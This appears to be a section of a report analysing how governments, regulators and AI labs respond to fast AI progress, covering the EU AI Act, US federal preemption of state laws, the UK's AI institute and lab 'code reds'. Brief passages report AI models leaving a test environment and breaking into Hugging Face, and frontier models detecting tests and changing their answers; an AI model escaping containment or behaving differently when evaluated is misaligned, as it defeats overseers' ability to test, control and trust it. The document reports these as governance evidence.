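A government could reasonably favour division on one question about AI and oppose it on another. If countries adopt different rules for AI in primary schools, each can see how the others' pupils fare before changing its own rules. But if a company in the least strict country releases a dangerous model that anyone can download, the stricter countries will face the danger too.

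## How can rigidity be told apart from slowness, self-interest or sound caution?

Suppose a national agency licenses financial advisers. To keep a licence, an adviser has to pass an exam, take 30 hours of training a year and pay compensation for negligent advice. Then a company releases an AI model that advises people on their savings, and a million people start using it. Two months later the agency announces that any company offering such a service needs the ordinary adviser's licence.

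The officials may have chosen a familiar rule because they felt threatened. They may also have chosen it because a new law would take three years, because human advisers lobbied for it, or because they wanted to learn more before doing anything they couldn't undo. The announcement would look the same in every case. To tell which explanation is right, an observer has to learn how the officials made this decision and how they used to make similar ones.

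### Signs of rigidity and segmentation

Threat rigidity should be visible in what officials read, who decides and which procedures they use, and segmentation should be visible in how institutions deal with each other. For each sign, the table gives an observation that would count against the theory and another cause that could produce the same sign.

| Sign | What the records would show | What would count against the theory | Another possible cause |
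|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower information | Officials consult fewer kinds of people and consider fewer options than before | They bring in new critics and change the plan in response | Companies withhold the evidence |
| Concentrated control | The director makes decisions that a committee used to make | Junior staff gain the power to decide or to object | The decision matters more than earlier ones did |
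| Reliance on old routines | Officials apply a familiar procedure without comparing it with others | They try an unfamiliar procedure, or keep the old one after testing alternatives | The law allows nothing else |
| Lost coordination | Agencies stop sharing data and issue conflicting rules | They go on sharing data and accept one another's decisions | The agencies never worked together |

The number of sources an agency consults can be a misleading measure of the range of views it hears. An agency that consults 50 banks has more sources than one that consults five banks, five consumer groups and five computer scientists, but it probably hears a narrower range of views.

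Reliance on an old routine is weak evidence on its own, because nearly every rival explanation predicts it too.

"Threat rigidity" has become a pejorative term, as Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) pointed out, but none of these signs shows that the decision was wrong. The adviser's exam is a poor safeguard if the model passes it easily and the real danger is that a million people get the same bad advice, but the duty to pay compensation may suit the new service very well.

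### Slow laws and late evidence

The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. They give the example of rules that require developers to manage risks more closely once the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. A rule can become outdated in this way even if the people who wrote it were calm and listened to everyone.

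Procedures can also be slow before any threat arises. Interviewees in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, a 2026 study of critical infrastructure, described four-year regulatory cycles and five-year planning cycles. One said that an organisation on a five-year cycle was "not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". Meanwhile, staff were using AI tools that their employers had not approved. The official plans alone would not have shown how quickly people in these organisations were changing their work.

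*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI that acts through robots and other machines, separates the time before officials can see a change from the time they take to act on it. Suppose the AI adviser becomes popular in January, and the agency gets reliable figures in July and opens a review in December. The agency took five months to act on the figures. If it usually takes that long to open a review, there is no extra delay for threat rigidity to explain.

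A widening gap between AI and the law doesn't show that lawmakers have become more rigid, because the gap can also widen when AI improves faster. If a law takes three years to prepare and some measure of AI capability doubles every year, the measure grows eightfold in that time. If it doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold, even though the lawmakers have worked at the same speed.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also warn that institutional inertia might cause regulators, democratic procedures and legal frameworks to lag behind if AI began to accelerate its own progress. They do not measure that inertia, and their rough calculation suggested that the acceleration had not begun. It would require each one-point rise in an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated about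 9%, though they noted that the figure had been rising.

Evidence about risks can also arrive late. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lead to useless or harmful policies, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Developers know what safety problems arose during training and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, so an agency may have few sources through no fault of its own. One way to check is to see what the officials asked for and what they did with the answer. If they requested the AI adviser's error rates and the company refused, information was scarce, but if the company sent the figures and nobody opened the file, the officials' attention had narrowed.

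### Vetoes, income and competition

An old rule can survive because too many people have to agree on a new one. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination can require long negotiations among countries with different priorities and values, and ministries within one country can have the same trouble. Suppose five bodies must all approve a new kind of licence, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance of approval is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so most such proposals would fail even though every body was open to change.

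Existing advisers may want AI companies to need a licence because it protects their income. Their own use of AI is a good test of this motive. Advisers who are only protecting their fees will oppose AI services for the public but use a similar model to write reports for their own clients. Advisers who have fallen back on habit are more likely to reject both.

An official might pick the existing licence out of self-interest, because applying an existing rule is unlikely to get them fired. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues use "defensive decision making" for choosing a less effective but safer option that protects the decision-maker if something goes wrong, and describe it as widespread across occupations. It is hard to distinguish from threat rigidity because fear leads to a familiar choice in both. But a defensive official may have studied a better option and rejected it for personal reasons,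 while a rigid one may never have looked for one. Private notes or early drafts could show whether the official considered alternatives.

Yang, Secchi and Homberg argue that defensive routines, which people use to avoid embarrassment and threat, are especially prominent in the public sector because it relies on procedures and rules. A public agency may therefore look rigid even in an ordinary year. Both groups of researchers developed questionnaires to measure defensiveness, and an agency could give one to its staff before a crisis and again during it.

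A leader may also take over decisions out of ambition. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Threat rigidity would not explain a minister who takes control of AI policy for this reason, because the minister is responding to an opportunity rather than a threat.

Competitive pressure to move quickly can produce some of the same signs as threat rigidity in a frontier lab. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Its executives might then leave the decision to three people because a group that small can meet the same day. If lack of time is the whole explanation, the executives should still read a finished one-page safety report and consult more widely when the deadline moves back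 a month. Threat rigidity predicts that they will neglect the report even when they have time to read it. A rival's release can create both a deadline and a threat, so both explanations may be right.

### When waiting makes sense

Waiting can be valuable when a mistake is hard to reverse. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that being able to act differently later has a value of its own if new information may arrive.

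Suppose the agency could approve AI advice for the whole country today. Approval is equally likely to bring benefits worth £100 million or cause lasting losses of £80 million. If the agency waits a year, it will learn which outcome to expect, but the delay will reduce the possible benefits to £80 million.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 | £10 million |
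| Wait a year, then approve only if the service is safe | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 | £40 million |
| Approve now, if the agency could stop the harm after losing £10 million | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 | £45 million |

Waiting is £30 million better than approving the service now if the losses are permanent, but approving it now is slightly better if the agency can withdraw it quickly.

The year's wait is worthwhile only because the agency learns something. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning that comes with time from learning that comes with wider use of a technology. Scaling up can make a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw, while waiting delays any benefits. A trial is often a useful compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a limited expense that lets a firm learn how AI works in its own operations while leaving the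 larger decision open. A firm that only waits can watch the technology improve, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own operations.

Waiting can also be reckless. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when an AI developer should set aside an extra period for safety research. In its model, the hazard at the start of that period is

w = h(F) × e^(−S)

where h(F) is the hazard that models of capability F would pose without any safety knowledge, and S is the amount of safety knowledge so far. With invented figures, if h(F) is 4% a year and S is 0.7, the actual hazard is about 2%. If the developer puts off the research until h(F) has doubled and has learned nothing more by then, the hazard has doubled to about 4%. Postponing the research can pay only if stronger models make it more productive and earlier knowledge would have lost its value, and even then the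 extra danger may be too great.

The agency would therefore be cautious if it postponed approval to study the AI adviser, but not if it postponed the study itself. Cautious officials should also want more information as the stakes rise, whereas rigid ones take in less. Saying "we need more evidence" is weak evidence of caution because it is easy to say. A date for reconsidering the decision and a plan for collecting data would both be better evidence.

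### Why the order of events matters

In threat rigidity, officials first perceive a threat, then consider less information and concentrate control in fewer hands. If a new director abolished an agency's advisory committee in 2023 and nobody there worried about AI until 2025, the change was not a response to AI.

Documents from the time are the best way to date the threat. Internal memos are more useful than speeches, because an agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to sound alarmed in public. The memos may also show whom officials blamed and whether they expected to succeed, and both affect whether Staw and colleagues would predict tighter control.

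A before-and-after comparison is still not enough if something else changed at the same time. In their study of leaking knowledge, discussed earlier, Asija and Ringov addressed this by using court rulings made at different times in fourteen US states. The rulings rejected a doctrine under which a company could stop an employee from joining a rival if the move would inevitably reveal its secrets. Because the dates differed, the study could compare firms that had just become more exposed to leaks with firms elsewhere that had not, so a national recession is a less likely explanation for the difference.

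Researchers could compare agencies in a similar way. Suppose the financial advice agency consulted 40 outside groups on each major decision before its officials began to see AI as a danger, and 15 afterwards. Suppose also that, over the same period, a pensions regulator whose officials felt little threat went from 38 groups to 30.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened agency | 40 | 15 | −25 |
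| Less threatened agency | 38 | 30 | −8 |

Budget cuts or a new consultation law might explain a fall of eight at both agencies. The threat may explain the remaining fall of 17, provided the two agencies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is a strong assumption, but it is more believable if their numbers rose and fell together in earlier years.

For segmentation, the comparison is between faster- and slower-changing fields, and joint work should decline only after the change speeds up.

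### What would explain the adviser's licence?

The agency's announcement fits all of the explanations below. Each needs some further fact to support it.

| Explanation | A fact that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Threat rigidity | After an alarmed memo, the director took the decision away from a committee, skipped the usual consultation and considered no other rule |
| Slow legislation | Officials designed a better licence, but the law it needs will take three years |
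| Late evidence | They asked the company for error rates and never received them |
| Too many vetoes | They proposed a new rule and the finance ministry blocked it |
| Protection of income | The advisers' association wrote the first draft and exempted its members' own AI tools |
| Defensive officials | Private notes rank another rule higher but call it a risk to the director's career |
| Competition | Officials hurried because a neighbouring country was about to attract AI companies with a licence of its own |
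| Sound caution | The licence expires after a year, and a trial with 5,000 customers will report before then |

If the agency normally takes 18 months to issue a decision, general slowness is a poor explanation for one that took two months. Slow legislation could still explain why the officials used an old rule instead of a new one.

More than one explanation may be true. The advisers' association might have lobbied a frightened director who no longer heard from anyone else. The association's wish to protect fees would then explain where the proposal came from, and threat rigidity would explain why nobody argued against it. To judge how much the rigidity mattered, a researcher could look for a similar agency that received the same proposal but kept its usual consultation. If that agency adopted the same licence, the director's narrower consultation probably made little difference.

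## How have governments and regulators responded to AI?

An observer with access to memos, drafts and consultation lists could settle the case of the adviser's licence. The public record of AI policy consists mostly of laws, votes, orders and press reports, which show who decided and when, but seldom what they had read or whom they had stopped consulting. It is therefore better evidence of segmentation, which happens in public, than of rigidity, much of which happens in meetings.

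### The EU's law meets the chatbot

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the proposal as product-safety law, meant mainly to harmonise the rules for selling and using AI across the single market. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. The current law, for example, bans social scoring, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, and places few or no duties on most other systems (European Commission, *AI Act*).

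This routine suits a program that does one job, but it works badly for a chatbot, because the same model can write poems and sort CVs. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein and his co-authors. Threat rigidity would predict that alarmed lawmakers then listened to fewer people and forced the new models into existing categories.

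The Council, which represents the member governments, did something close to the second of these. In late 2022 it proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later. But this was just after ChatGPT's launch, so the governments had probably negotiated most of the text before ChatGPT could have alarmed them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes the proposal to intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that use their models. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its explanation fits the timing better than fear does.

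The European Parliament's draft of 14 June 2023, by contrast, was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. It defined foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and others can adapt to many tasks. The Parliament wanted developers to look for risks, test their models and document them early, whatever the models' eventual use. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted this approach. The two sides reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

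Most of the final law's provisions still concern product safety and standards, but lawmakers added separate definitions and duties for general-purpose models. Adding something unfamiliar to the old routine counts against rigidity. Control had not narrowed either. The 36-hour session put the decision in few hands, but the EU ordinarily finishes its laws in closed talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. De Schryver advised looking for traces of bargaining or of orders, and this text shows traces of bargaining. Failure-driven search explains the law better than threat rigidity does.

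### Why the EU delayed part of the law

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that businesses using AI to analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications would have until December 2027, instead of August 2026, to comply with the full rules.

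The European Parliament and the Council failed to agree on the Digital Omnibus on AI in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*), six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

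| Part of the law | What happened to its timetable |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as sorting CVs | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where firms can test AI under supervision | Deadline delayed to 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Began on 2 August 2026 as planned |
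| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | New rule, from December 2026 |

The main delay was officially meant to give the sector time to put standards in place. Standards are technical documents that set out how a company can meet a general duty such as "human oversight", and the bodies that write them had repeatedly missed their deadlines. Without standards, a company that has to comply must guess what a regulator will accept.

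The EU also had a wider motive. A Council statement on *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the amendments to a campaign for lighter regulation. National leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Commission has since proposed ten packages covering subjects including farming, defence and the environment. The packages outside AI offer a comparison, much like the less threatened pensions regulator in the earlier example. Fear of AI is unlikely to explain why the EU cut duties for software companies if it was cutting them for farmers at the same time.

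Late standards and worries about competitiveness therefore explain the delay better than rigidity does. Sound caution explains part of it, since the new dates are fixed and companies will know more by then. But if a faulty program rejects someone for a job in 2027, that person will lack most of the protection the law promised for 2026.

The EU can evidently change an AI law within a year when a deadline is close and most of its members want the change, so slow procedure is a weaker explanation than it seems. The original law took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the amendments took about eight months. They included a new prohibition, which followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok.

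### A new enforcer with 36 testers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

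The powers took effect just after a serious incident. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post, and he called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reported both statements in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

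The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the right to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads them as a sign of active enforcement. By November the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

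Officials who ask for more evidence after a scare are doing the opposite of what threat rigidity predicts. The AI Office also has outside advisers, and on 16 November it briefed an advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum had just elected two co-chairs, one from a civil-society organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. Two days later, the member states compared their experience of applying the law at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate enforcement.

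None of this proves that the advice changes any decisions. An agency can hold a forum and ignore it, and this forum was only at its second meeting. Researchers and campaigners complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A stronger test will come when the AI Office has the companies' answers and must decide whether to inspect a model or impose a fine.

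National governments have been much slower. They had to name a single point of contact for supervising AI products by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 EU members had told the Commission they had done so. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that 14 countries had named no authority at all by the deadline. Those that acted chose different designs. Spain set up a central AI agency, while Finland divided the work among its existing regulators.

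This patchwork is better described as a system being built slowly than as segmentation, because these authorities had never supervised AI together and so had no cooperation to lose. They share a law and a board where they exchange experience. The slow pace could still hurt people in the countries that are furthest behind.

The amendments also clarified when the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises an AI system whose developer also built the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for such systems in policing, border control, the courts and finance. Within the EU, this appears to centralise control, but the arrangement makes sense even if officials do not feel threatened, because one office can question a company that sells the same chatbot in 27 countries more easily than 27 offices can.

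### Washington against the states

In the United States, the central dispute has been over who may regulate AI. States have passed laws including Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. Republicans in Washington have tried to stop states from enforcing such laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides conflicting state law. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described a renewed attempt in Congress on 19 November 2025. About three weeks later, President Donald Trump acted on the issue without Congress.

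The table shows how the dispute continued. Most of its entries come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The account of the bill in July also draws on Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump | Ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones |
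| 20 March 2026 | White House | Asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 14 May | Colorado's governor | Signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI Act |
| 1 July | Federal Trade Commission | Voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict |
| 23 July | Members of both parties in the House | Introduced the FRONTIER Act, a national law for the most advanced models |
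| 3 November | Voters | Gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027 |
| 19 November | Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the bill | Proposed that stronger state laws should survive |

Control moved upwards, from Congress and the states to the president and the attorney general. But threat rigidity otherwise fits poorly, because the White House seems to have seen AI mainly as an opportunity and the states' laws as the obstacle.

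A simpler explanation for the president's order than threat rigidity is that bills can be blocked at many points in Congress. He issued the order after attempts to pass preemption there had stalled, and passing AI legislation has remained difficult. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. A president who wants a quick result has good reason to bypass Congress, whether or not he feels threatened.

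Self-interest matters too, because companies benefit from facing one set of federal rules instead of fifty sets of state rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a network of campaign groups that wants one federal law to override state laws. Its funders include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups on that side spent $27.9 million on the 2026 elections, while groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Because both sides spent money, it is hard to attribute the policy to lobbying alone.

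Segmentation fits better because the federal government is using lawsuits and the loss of grants against states that regulate AI, and the two levels of government dispute who has authority. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote that the president has no power to "eliminate" state laws. His organisation made the same objection to the Federal Trade Commission. By late November no court had ruled on the task force's approach or the commission's theory, so companies could not be sure which rules applied.

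It is less clear that fast change in AI caused the split. The federal government and the states have fought over many slow-moving subjects, and they had no joint system of AI regulation to break down. The argument for segmentation would be stronger if federal and state officials had shared evidence and accepted one another's decisions when AI was changing more slowly, and then stopped.

Colorado shows how such a conflict can waste the benefits of divided authority. Other states could have seen how the 2024 law affected employers, applicants and software companies, then copied or avoided it. But xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center says it drops many important requirements for safety and testing. A rigid legislature would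 not have changed its routine as Colorado did, but the lawsuits gave the state a reason to change that had nothing to do with how well the rules worked.

### What the midterms changed

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower proposal that followed in July, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and set rules for businesses that use AI.

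In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could still set a shorter deadline.

| State's existing deadline | If federal law replaces state law | If federal law is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| None | 15 days | 15 days |

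A federal floor lets a cautious state set stricter rules, and other states can learn from the result. Its weakness is that it is not always easy to tell which law is more protective. If a state demands reports within three days but only from the five largest companies, somebody has to decide whether its law is more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast lists this as an open question.

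The election changed the bargaining over AI legislation. The morning after, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models and narrower preemption.

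Trump keeps the power to veto bills, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and Democrats would need many more seats to override him. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even Hashim's highest figures leave the Democrats 29 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill after a defeat of this size, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

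Voters' views on AI are hard to gauge. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of noise or electricity bills. Hashim judged that AI had decided only some local races and ballot measures.

Whatever the voters meant, the dispute now looks less like the stalemate Babüroğlu described. Members of both parties sponsor the leading bill, and its treatment of the states has softened in each version since June. Elections can ease divisions that a trade association or a group of firms usually can't.

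### Britain's technical institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to learn more about frontier AI. The institute's job was to test the most capable models before their release, which was new work, so officials had no old routine to defend. It hired testers and built a testing platform called Inspect, which it made free for anyone to use. In its report on trends in frontier AI, the institute found that models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience.

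Creating the institute was nearly the opposite of restricting information. It also resembles the structural separation that helped Gilbert's newspapers, but the institute has less authority than Gilbert recommended. It cannot demand a model from a company or block a release, and labs can stop cooperating at any time. No rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a lab refuses. Ministers proposed a bill to make the tests compulsory, but it had not passed by early 2026.

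In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security, leaving out bias, discrimination and wider social harms. Such narrowing is one sign of threat rigidity, but there is no clear evidence that a new threat prompted it. Ministers made the choice, and Rost calls it a political decision. A government that wanted to appear friendlier to business, or to concentrate a small staff on the gravest risks, might have done the same.

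Officials can read every test result and still misjudge a model if it behaves well only during tests. Rost cites research in which frontier models could detect testing with almost 80% accuracy and then adjust their answers. Scarce or unreliable evidence explains such misjudgments better than narrow attention does.

The institute's relations with its foreign counterparts offer a clearer case of segmentation. Several countries formed a network of similar institutes in Seoul in May 2024 to coordinate their tests. The United States later withdrew from commitments to test models jointly, and Rost judges that the network's coordinating role exists increasingly in name only. The case is clearer because cooperation existed and then declined, which no one can show for the American states or the EU's national authorities.

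The best explanation for the decline may nonetheless be political. A new administration took office in Washington in January 2025 and revoked its predecessor's safety requirements for AI within days. AI was improving quickly before and after that month, so the speed of change can't easily explain the timing. The EU is now trying to restore some cooperation. According to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, it hopes the US midterms will make a global agreement on AI more likely and is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

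### Six questions about AI governance

Rost compared several of these arrangements by asking the same six questions from political theory about each. The possible ratings are strong, adequate, strained and failing. "Strained" means that an arrangement only partly meets a requirement and would need reform to do better, and "failing" means that nothing in place meets the core of the requirement.

The sample ranged from simple AI to the most capable. It started with programs that help American judges estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Next came the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices that use AI, followed by the EU AI Act, the UK institute, and the voluntary safety commitments of frontier labs.

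| Question | Sentencing tools | FDA | EU AI Act | UK institute | Lab commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: do those affected get reasons they could accept? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability: can an independent body demand answers and impose penalties? | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI? | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
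| Non-domination: can affected people challenge decisions? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the level where it works? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience: would it withstand the failure of one part? | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| **Strained or failing** | **3** | **1** | **3** | **4** | **6** |

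Rost also rated the international inspection of nuclear materials, which people often propose as a model for AI, but left it out of these counts. Rost did not assess China because doing so fairly would have required reading its regulations in Chinese.

The counts give strained and failing ratings equal weight. If a strained rating scored one point and a failing rating two, the FDA would still have one point and the EU AI Act three, but the UK institute would have five and the lab commitments ten. The order would stay the same, but the gap between the top two would be wider.

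Rost's rating of the voluntary commitments on corrigibility looks inconsistent with the rating of the UK institute. The corrigibility question is about outsiders, and no outsider can force a lab to change or withdraw a model under a voluntary commitment. Yet Rost rated the commitments as only strained, because labs can correct their own systems, and rated the institute as failing, because it can't compel the labs. Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate the commitments as failing. That change would leave the total at six.

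A bigger weakness is that one person devised the questions, chose the cases and gave all 36 ratings. Rost sets out the evidence for each rating so that others can disagree with it, and describes the patterns as hypotheses that several independent raters should check.

Rost warns against concluding from the counts that governance gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because the cases also differ in how well designed the institutions are. For example, the FDA has regulated products since 1906 and can order dangerous devices off the market, while the labs' commitments date from 2023 and are not binding. The ratings could therefore reflect the strength of the models, the weakness of the institutions, or both. Sorting the cases by each factor makes this problem easier to see.

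| | Simpler AI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker institution | Sentencing tools: 3 | UK institute: 4; lab commitments: 6 |
| Stronger institution | FDA: 1 | No case |

The EU AI Act doesn't fit neatly in any of the four cells, because it covers every kind of AI and much of the system for carrying it out was not working when Rost rated it. The sentencing tools score worse than the FDA even though their AI is simpler, so the design of institutions matters. To find out how much capability matters, researchers would need to study a well-designed institution with legal power over frontier models. The EU's AI Office might become one now that it can inspect models and fine their makers. Researchers would learn more by rating it again after a year or two of enforcement than by adding another voluntary scheme to the comparison.

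Rost did not set out to test threat rigidity, and the ratings cannot test it because they describe each arrangement at roughly one point in time. They do not show whether an arrangement became narrower or more centralised after its leaders began to worry. The lab commitments, for instance, had weak outside supervision from the beginning. A regulator may also have poor ratings because it is new, underfunded or legally powerless, even if its officials are curious and its meetings are open.

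The FDA is rated as strained only on resilience, largely because it lost about 15% of its workforce while more devices are arriving for review. The staff cut doesn't show that the agency is failing to listen. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI but none based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The absence of generative AI devices could reflect caution, a lack of suitable tests or a shortage of good applications.

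The FDA has also changed how it approves changes to medical devices, one of its central routines. A manufacturer normally needs new approval for each significant change, which is awkward for software that improves every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes in advance. For example, the FDA could let a company retrain a program that looks for tumours in chest scans on new scans, as long as the program still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test. The FDA could require a new review if the program falls below that or starts to diagnose another disease.

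A rigid regulator would have reviewed every update in the old way or refused them all. The plan works because reviewers can still measure what the program does. Rost doubts that it would work as well for a model that can detect the test and behave differently during it.

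## How have AI labs responded to rivals and to their own models?

A frontier lab whose model can tell when it is being tested faces the problem Rost foresaw for the FDA, and its competitors may soon release something better. These two threats could push the lab's leaders in opposite directions. Staw and colleagues' account implies that leaders should tighten control in response to a rival's new model, while bad behaviour by the lab's own model should lead to dissent. However, executives may see that behaviour as an engineering problem they can solve.

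### Two code reds

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, warned that the chatbot could threaten Google's search engine (Fortune, 2025). In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. The merger moved decisions to fewer people and probably made Google's research less varied, because the two groups had often pursued different ideas.

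But Google's managers also gave up their old reluctance to let the public use its chatbots. Its researchers had built a capable one before ChatGPT appeared, and two months after the code red the company announced a public chatbot, Bard. Threat rigidity predicts both tighter control and a retreat to routine, but Google showed only tighter control. That control doesn't seem to have crippled the company, since by late 2025 its Gemini 3 model was good enough to alarm OpenAI.

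Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red of his own in a memo on 1 December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Managers held daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that OpenAI was counting on several of the postponed projects to reach its goal of breaking even by 2030.

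Of the three companies' responses to rivals described here, OpenAI's comes closest to threat rigidity. The threat came from outside, the order came from the top, and the company went back to the product it knew best. But each of these facts has another explanation. ChatGPT was OpenAI's flagship, and a company without enough staff or computing power to do everything has to choose. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a Fortune (2025) conference that the aim was to speed up improvement in a few chosen areas. Giving up expected income to recover a lost lead is also the kind of gamble prospect theory predicts.

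OpenAI's retreat from agents was also short. By the following July, it was running them in large enough groups to cause the break-in at Hugging Face. To establish rigidity, a researcher would need to know whom Altman listened to before and after Gemini 3 came out, which press reports of the memo don't cover.

### Meta spends and reorganises

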